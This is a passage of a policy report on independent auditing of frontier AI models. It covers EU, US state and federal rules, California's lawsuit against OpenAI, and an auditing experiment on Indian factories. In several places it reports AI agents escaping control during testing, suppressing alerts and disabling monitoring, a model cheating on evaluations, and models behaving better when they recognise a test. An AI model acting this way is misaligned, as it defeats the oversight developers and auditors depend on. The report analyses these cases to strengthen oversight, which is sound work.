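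A chatbot that searches the web might also count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. That is far above the 45 million threshold for the strictest duties, but those duties apply only once the Commission designates a service. Even then, researchers would gain rights to data about the search service but not necessarily the right to test an unreleased model.

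### Objections about secrecy and cost

During the drafting of the Code, companies argued that its demands for outside access went too far. According to one submission, giving evaluators enough time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access went well beyond what developers normally did. Another proposed that the Code encourage outside testing before release only when a model posed new risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available.

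The main reason for outside testing is that a developer, even one with the best experts, may have a reason to keep quiet about what they find. The second submission does not address this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues more reasonably that outside assessments complement internal ones but can't replace them, because a developer's own staff know its systems better. The Code is consistent with this view, since it requires both.

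European rules include safeguards for developers' secrets. Under the Code, outside evaluators need security procedures and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer can keep the model on its own machines and let evaluators work on site or through an API, and it can require background checks for anyone who might get access to unreleased weights. Experts appointed by the Commission have a legal duty of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss them if they fail to protect business secrets. These safeguards can't eliminate the risk of a leak, but they resemble the precautions a developer would take with a new employee.

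Delay is a stronger objection for small companies, because a four-week search for an evaluator followed by four weeks of testing could seriously set back a start-up's release. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for support, and the exception for similarly safe models spares many minor updates from this testing. Large developers can plan the search and the tests alongside their own testing, so the extra delay should be modest if they start early.

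## American laws and pledges on outside audits

Congress has not given any American regulator a power like the European Commission's to demand access to an AI model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. A bill in Congress would require stricter audits than Illinois does, but it would override all three state laws. The White House has relied on a voluntary pledge.

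The table compares these instruments. (A dash means that published accounts describe no rule on the point.)

| Instrument | Who is covered | What an outsider must examine | Who picks the outsider | What the outsider may see | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework and the law's disclosure rules, every year from 2028 | The developer | All materials "reasonably necessary" | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
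| California SB 53 | Much the same developers | Nothing | The developer, if it hires anyone | No right of access | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Nothing | The developer, if it hires anyone | No right of access | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want the state's approval | Nothing | The developer, if it hires anyone | No right of access | The criteria for approval | Loss of approval |
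| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | — | — | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), yearly audit | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed verifier | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, at least every six months | The developer, from a licensed group | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems, unredacted | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million per violation per day |
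| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | — | — | — | — | None |

### Disclosure without an audit

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes both laws as sharing a template with the Illinois law, so the Illinois text is a good guide to them. Under that template, the developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, and must state in each model's report how far outside evaluators took part.

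A developer could comply by stating that it used no outside testers. The public would then know whether any outsider had tested the model, but not whether the developer had turned one away.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### How an Illinois audit works

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. The audits start a year later, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

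Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety, but not a licence. Their audits must follow generally accepted standards, which exist for financial audits but are mostly still proposals for frontier models. In practice the developer decides whether a firm qualifies, and the state can object only afterwards, by suing over an inadequate audit.

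The developer then hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on site.

The law gives auditors a right of access to "materials", but it does not mention staff or the model itself. An auditor could argue that it has to interview engineers to check compliance, and a developer could disagree. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so an auditor can't go to court over a refusal. Refusing access is also not on the list of punishable violations, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without proper access is not the audit the law requires.

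The law's whistleblower protections have a similar gap. They cover safety staff who report a serious danger to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but they don't mention reports to the auditor. An employee who feared losing their job for talking to outsiders, as Korbak says he did at OpenAI, would have no clear protection under this law for telling the auditor.

After the audit, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but the law does not require it to show the full report even to the attorney general.

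A bad report also does not oblige the developer to adopt the recommendations or stop using a model. The attorney general can seek a fine if the developer broke its own framework. A first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue, whereas the European Commission can fine up to 3% of revenue. A developer that expected a damaging audit might prefer to skip it and pay the fine.

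### Whose standard does the auditor apply?

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers 20 working days with every new model, but once gives them only ten. An auditor would probably have to report this as a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a fine. A second developer promises only to consider outside tests where appropriate, and never runs any. Its auditor may find full compliance, even though the second developer gives the public less protection than the first.

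Illinois law requires a developer's framework to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, but sets almost no minimum for what the developer must promise in it. A developer that writes a vague framework therefore faces less risk from the audit.

The requirements that the auditor checks include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could make the audits tougher. A thorough auditor could compare a developer's published safety claims with its internal records, which would be verification in the strict sense. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake would often escape a fine, but an auditor could still describe it.

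The yearly audit does not cover the law's separate duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois defines those incidents much as California does, so developers could argue there too that an attack like the one on Hugging Face need not be reported.

### California approves verifiers but requires no audit

California has done the reverse of Illinois. SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, sets up a system for approving auditors as "independent verification organizations" but doesn't require anyone to hire one.

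The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An applicant must submit its qualifications, its proposed tests and methods, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether the companies it assesses control it. The agency can suspend or end the approval of a verifier that misrepresents its work, loses its independence, or has poor security.

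A developer that wants an assessment then hires a verifier for a market-rate fee that doesn't depend on the result. The law gives the verifier no right of access, so the verifier sees only what the contract allows.

If the verifier finds a problem, neither it nor the developer has to tell anyone. The verifier's annual report to the agency and the legislature covers its methods, its funding and changes to its application, but not what it found at a particular company. A developer could therefore commission an assessment and withhold the results if it disliked them. This is selective disclosure, the most advantageous strategy in the worked example.

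The law gives developers one incentive to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer with a clean report will show it to the court. A bad report could also come out in the lawsuit, which might discourage developers from commissioning audits only for show, or from commissioning them at all.

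An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to set both minimum standards and stricter "advanced" ones, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

AB 1405, enacted on the same day, covers the registration of AI auditors. Its 2025 version created an enrolment process and set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). California now has two laws about AI auditors, but SB 53 does not require frontier developers to have an independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

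### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four other members of the House. It would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses the problem of vague frameworks by requiring the verifier to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whatever the developer has promised. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. But the verifier's test is hard to apply. The verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small and very uncertain chance of a cyberattack that causes more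 than $1 billion in damage, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

To get a licence, a verifier would submit a detailed plan of its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find the verifier independent of the AI industry. The verifier could lose its licence if it approved safeguards that turned out to be inadequate, but not if it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives the verifier a strong reason to look for faults. However, the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they engaged in wilful misconduct.

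The right of access is much stronger than in Illinois. It expressly covers staff and systems, and refusing it could cost a very large developer $1 million a day. The developer's security rules for verifiers must be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report must describe any material limits on its work. Under these terms, OpenAI would probably find it hard to justify the approved list of employees in its agreement with Apollo.

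After a bad finding, the bill sets out these steps:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is enough.
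4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government the key findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report. Officials can read the full version and review any redactions that look too broad.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

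The bill is weakest when a danger is serious but not imminent. The developer must explain its response and publish the findings, but the bill itself doesn't require the developer to fix the problem. The Under Secretary's regulations could require this, because they must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

If the bill had been law at the time of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours, because the bill counts any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. The Under Secretary could then have ordered a special assessment by a verifier with full access. The assessment would not have been limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI.

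The audit requirements in Illinois and in the federal bill could both miss a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has anything to sell. A company with $400 million in revenue is exempt from the Illinois audit however much it spends on training, and one with less than $50 million in revenue is exempt from the audits in the federal bill.

### Federal attempts to override the states

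The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers to address catastrophic risks. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets.

Read literally, the section on state laws would suspend the state rules before the federal ones began. That section contains no delay, but developers would have a year to publish frameworks and start yearly audits. Until then, they would have no legal duty to do either. Licensed verifiers would come later still, up to a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on the work. Congress could easily close the gap by letting the state laws run until the federal duties start.

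Illinois offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate audits. Its law lets a developer comply by meeting a federal rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict and requires independent audits.

The bill grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two Democrats supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

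State attorneys general opposed earlier attempts to override state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 of them objected to a proposed clause in the annual defence bill that would have overridden these laws (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). A month later, a smaller group objected when the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might use its own powers to do the same (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The attorneys general argued that states need to be free to protect their residents.

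### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that he called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding and gives auditors no right of access that a court could enforce.

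The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with four evaluators to it. But as those agreements show, a company can keep a promise to admit outsiders and still decide a lot for itself. A company that breaks such a promise could face legal consequences if it had used the promise to mislead the public, which is part of California's case against OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit as a route to evidence

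California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct created a public nuisance. Both claims rest on general laws rather than AI-specific ones. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

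A state's legal powers can produce evidence that a developer has not offered to outside investigators. The outside investigators in August had examined one incident. In October, Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

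If the case continues, the state can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. It could ask for the staff messages about the June 27 warning, which OpenAI's embedded evaluators can't read. OpenAI could contest a request, but a judge would decide.

Discovery is a poor substitute for regular audits. It starts after something has gone wrong and can take years. A court may keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement could end the case before much of the evidence becomes public. The state's lawyers will look mainly for evidence that helps them win, which may not be what engineers need to prevent the next attack.

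The lawsuit could also make developers less candid. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers for rival developers may well advise them to publish less. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem, because developers could no longer avoid producing such evidence by staying quiet.

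OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models broke into three companies. But it is not a defense against the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, and no court has yet ruled on that allegation.

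The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named OpenAI entities, the penalties could reach $400,000. The court may count violations differently, but the order and the surrender of profits probably matter far more than the penalties. The FRONTIER Act would not obviously prevent this kind of lawsuit, because it preserves general laws that don't target AI developers.

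### Too weak or too burdensome?

Supporters mainly argue that disclosure laws leave the public to rely on what developers write about themselves. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in a press release about the law that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. Although his law is voluntary, it could build up a supply of competent verifiers whom a later law could require developers to hire.

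Critics who think that industry-backed laws entrench weak audits can point to several provisions, including SB 813's requirement that California consult working groups that include engineers from AI companies. Developers will therefore help shape the criteria for who may assess them. The state needs their expertise, but it would be wise to give them less influence over the rules on independence. A weak audit can also make a company look safer than it is, as New York City's hiring audits sometimes did.

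This criticism applies most strongly to the FRONTIER Act, even though its audit requirements are the strictest as written. If the Under Secretary licensed lenient verifiers or set low minimum requirements, no state could demand more. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were independent, which would help expose the problem but not correct it. California and Illinois can strengthen their own laws at any time unless Congress overrides them.

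The opposite criticism is that audits take time and money without making AI safer. Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would face at least one compliance audit and two assessments a year, and some of that work would overlap. A developer can also do well in a compliance audit because its paperwork is good, as the example of the two developers with different frameworks shows.

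Expense alone is a weak objection to these audits, because they apply only to very large companies. Even a $5 million audit would cost no more than 1% of the yearly revenue of any developer covered by the Illinois law. Whether an audit improves safety depends on what the auditor can examine. An Illinois auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its published framework could easily have missed the monitoring flaws that METR and Redwood Research found from inside the company.

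## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and Europe's Code of Practice, the developer chooses its outside auditor and will usually pay it too. An auditor that wants repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient. Lawmakers try to prevent lenient audits with rules on competence, fees and conflicts of interest. The best evidence on whether such rules are enough comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories and checked whether the auditors told the truth.

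### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plants' smoke and waste water, and reported to the plants and the regulator.

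The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed four people with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

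The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in the audit years 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 carried on as before. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
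4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that had kept the old audit system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

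| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from the pool and rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

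(The first three rows cover eight air and water pollutants. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

Under the old system, auditors wrongly passed almost three readings in ten. They tended to report figures just under the limit, presumably because those attracted less attention than very low ones. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, although the last two rows show that some auditors were still inventing convenient numbers.

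Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported fewer passes at the plants they were assigned than at the plants that hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. For AI, this suggests that an evaluator's good character is a weaker safeguard than the terms on which it works.

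### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

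The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity or water, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where a bad result had consequences. An AI audit law will probably change behaviour less if developers can publish a bad report and carry on as before.

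Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Four changes in one package

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Two comparisons give some hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group when pay for accuracy began, with no similar jump in the other group. Audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants where they had agreed their own terms with the client.

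The researchers argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If auditors get higher pay but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money without doing better audits. If somebody checks but the plant still hires the auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. A reformer who adopts only one part, such as the central pool, can't count on the same result.

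The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided auditing. In each group and each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants filed no report. Some were ineligible or had closed, while others may have preferred to risk a penalty. The regulator therefore faced much the same uncertainty as New York City does with employers that post no bias audit. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that did the rechecks might have started to collude with the auditors.

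### How far factory readings resemble AI tests

AI auditing and factory auditing involve a similar conflict of interest, but their measurements differ. A factory auditor compares a sample with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. A second team with the same equipment can repeat the reading soon afterwards, so a large and consistent gap between the two teams' readings is good evidence of cheating.

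AI evaluators have few such limits to test against, and two honest teams can get very different answers. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating. The Frontier Model Forum reports that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's results, and that exact replication may be impossible when it would reveal a developer's secrets.

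Rechecks could still work for standard tests. A developer would have to keep the exact version of the system it had given the auditor, and a second laboratory would rerun a random fifth of the tests. This would catch invented or careless results, but not an auditor that chose easy tests and reported the results accurately.

Paying for accuracy is harder to transfer to AI. If evaluators earned more for matching a second team's results, they would have a reason to use the same familiar methods as that team and avoid unusual experiments, which may be the only way to find an unexpected problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. AI researchers already know how to do this, since they planted a hidden objective in a model for the auditing game described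 earlier. A regulator could occasionally give an auditor a model with a known flaw, provided the auditor couldn't tell it from a real assignment.

Factories knew in advance when the auditor would visit, so they could turn on their pollution controls for the day. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a test may behave better during it, without any help from its developer.

### The auditor's calculation

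A simple inequality helps to compare the proposals for AI. Suppose an auditor has found a serious flaw and is deciding whether to play it down. Leniency pays if

*p* × *V* > *d* × *L*,

where *p* is how much an honest report would raise the chance of losing the client, *V* is the value of that client's future business, *d* is the chance that somebody exposes the lenient report, and *L* is what exposure would cost the auditor.

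An auditor might have four clients, each worth $5 million in future profit. If honestly reporting a flaw raises the chance of losing the client being audited by 40 percentage points (*p*), honesty costs an expected $2 million. If exposure for leniency would cost the auditor all four clients, the loss (*L*) is $20 million. At a 5% chance of exposure, leniency costs an expected $1 million, so the auditor plays down the flaw. If rechecks raise that chance to 20%, leniency costs $4 million and honesty is cheaper. If somebody else assigns the auditor and the client has no say in its future work, *p* falls to zero, and honesty is cheaper even at a 5% chance of exposure.

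An AI evaluator wants access to the developer's next model as well as fees, and it can't get that access anywhere else. The Hugging Face investigators admitted to feeling this pressure, although METR took no payment. For such an evaluator, *V* is mostly access. A reform that changes who pays but still lets the developer decide who gets access removes only part of the pressure.

### A pooled fund

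In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund similar to Gujarat's central pool. Leading developers would each contribute a small share of what they invest in general-purpose AI, for example 0.05% of capital spending. At 2025 levels, that came to roughly $10–50 million per company, in the same range as large American companies' financial audit fees. A non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. It would also set minimum qualifications, rotate assessors after a set period with one company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

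Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Their fund would remove that kind of tie between an auditor and a single client, so it reduces *p*.

The fund wouldn't reduce *p* to zero if developers collectively influenced it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial money. An assessor that embarrassed several of them might face different standards in the fund's next round. A company could also stop contributing after a bad report, since the plan doesn't require it to pay. A compulsory levy would be a more secure source of money.

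The plan has standards, accreditation and the principle that a second person reviews important work, but nothing like Gujarat's unannounced repeat readings. Without them, an assigned assessor with a guaranteed fee could do a superficial job. Rotation alone is unlikely to help much either. Gujarat already limited each firm to three years at a plant, and the plant then hired another lenient firm.

### Licensed verifiers

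In another group of proposals, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has proposed a version called "private governance". Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the advantage is that separate bodies build the system, test it and set the standard.

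Supporters of private verification argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the people who build them, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Private verifiers could hire better experts and compete to develop better tests. Connecticut is trying this on a small scale with a 2026 law that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

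In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Weil objects that competition would push verifiers toward leniency. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of securities could shop for the agency that would give the best rating. Duflo and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings of an agency paid by the companies it rated with those of an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

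A licence is meant to solve this by raising *L*, since a verifier that loses its licence loses every client. Weil objects that a government able to tell when a verifier is too lenient would need the same expertise whose absence was the reason for using private verifiers. This is partly right, because the regulator does need some experts of its own, but it needs far fewer to recheck a fifth of the work than to do all of it, and in Gujarat rechecking that proportion was enough to help. The regulator also has to be willing to use its power. Gujarat could already withdraw auditors' certificates under the old system, and false reports were still routine.

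Weil also objects to versions that protect certified developers from lawsuits, as an early form of California's SB 813 would have done. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to take any precaution that is worth its cost, and legal protection removes that reason for precautions that aren't needed to earn the certificate.

### Insurers who pay for their mistakes

Weil would replace the verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess their safety to set the premium. If an insurer overlooked a flaw and the model then caused damage, the insurer would pay. The insurer could hire the same specialists as a licensed verifier, but they would work for a company that loses money when they are wrong.

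Fire insurers backed the American testing laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. Weil thinks this still works because an appliance's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want serious tests. The people harmed by an AI system are often not its customers, so he thinks the customers won't demand enough safety.

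Insurers may have more reason than developers to invest in safety. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains this with fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the houses next door, but the owner gains nothing from protecting them and so spends too little on it. A company that insures the whole street gets most of the benefit. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain from research that made all their models safer.

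In the numerical example, suppose the flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $300 million claim that the insurer must pay in full. Ignoring the flaw costs the insurer an expected $30 million, far more than the $2 million it might lose by annoying the client. If the claim comes, the insurer has to pay it even if nobody finds out that it ignored the flaw.

The incentive nearly disappears for the worst disasters. Suppose another flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but an insurer with $5 billion in capital can lose only that much. Its expected loss is $500,000, so it would rather keep the client. Weil accepts this limit. He wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and the government to keep watching the risks that premiums don't reflect. Developers could also share the cost of a very large disaster,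 as American nuclear operators do when one of them has an accident.

He adds that many precautions serve both purposes. Better containment of tests, for example, would reduce the chance of both an ordinary break-in and something much worse. That seems right for containment but may not hold for every risk. An insurer whose claims came mostly from everyday chatbot errors would concentrate on those and might do little to check whether a model was deceiving its developer.

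Insurers also need good information. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Some insurers would rather avoid the problem. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article from AI Central, describes standard clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One of their worries is that thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

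Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, by charging more when they were unsure. Compulsory insurance would also put insurers in a strong position to demand access, because a developer that refused to be examined might be unable to get cover. The law would have to stop developers from buying policies from insurers they own, because the same company would then bear the loss and assess the risk again. The scheme also depends on liability law, because an insurer owes victims nothing if the developer isn't liable to them.

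### Government testers

A public body can test models itself, with staff whose salaries don't depend on any developer. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It finds that public bodies tended to do more of the work where the risks were serious and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. It recommends that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Private firms could do other audits under public supervision.

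Stein and colleagues also distinguish auditors that a company selects from private auditors that a public body appoints. Auditors selected by the company are tempted to be lenient so that it will select them again, while publicly appointed ones win repeat work through quality. Switching from company selection to public appointment is much the same change as the one in Gujarat. But their study describes how industries divide the work and doesn't measure which division produces better audits.

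Government testers also have weaknesses. An official who misses a flaw may face no consequences, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome bad test results. Gujarat's private audits existed because the High Court thought the state's inspections had failed. Stein and colleagues' rough first estimate is that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of employees for the work, which suggests that a small institute can't replace every other auditor.

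### Disclosure of conflicts

Under a more modest approach, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor must disclose its interests. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard has rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues also call for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

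Disclosure doesn't change the auditor's incentives much. A reader who knows that a developer paid for a report can trust it less, but can't tell whether the payment affected it. The waiting periods do more because they make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient evaluator with a job. Brundage and colleagues don't claim that such rules are enough. They call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also want developers, donors, investors and insurers to fund checks on the quality of audits.

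### How much confidence an audit deserves

An independent auditor can still know too little to justify a firm conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how firm a conclusion an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Confidence in the findings | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Limited, because much depends on information from the company | Yes, the best current practice |
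| AAL-2 | The system and the company's wider risks, with more non-public information | Higher, with less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Higher again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

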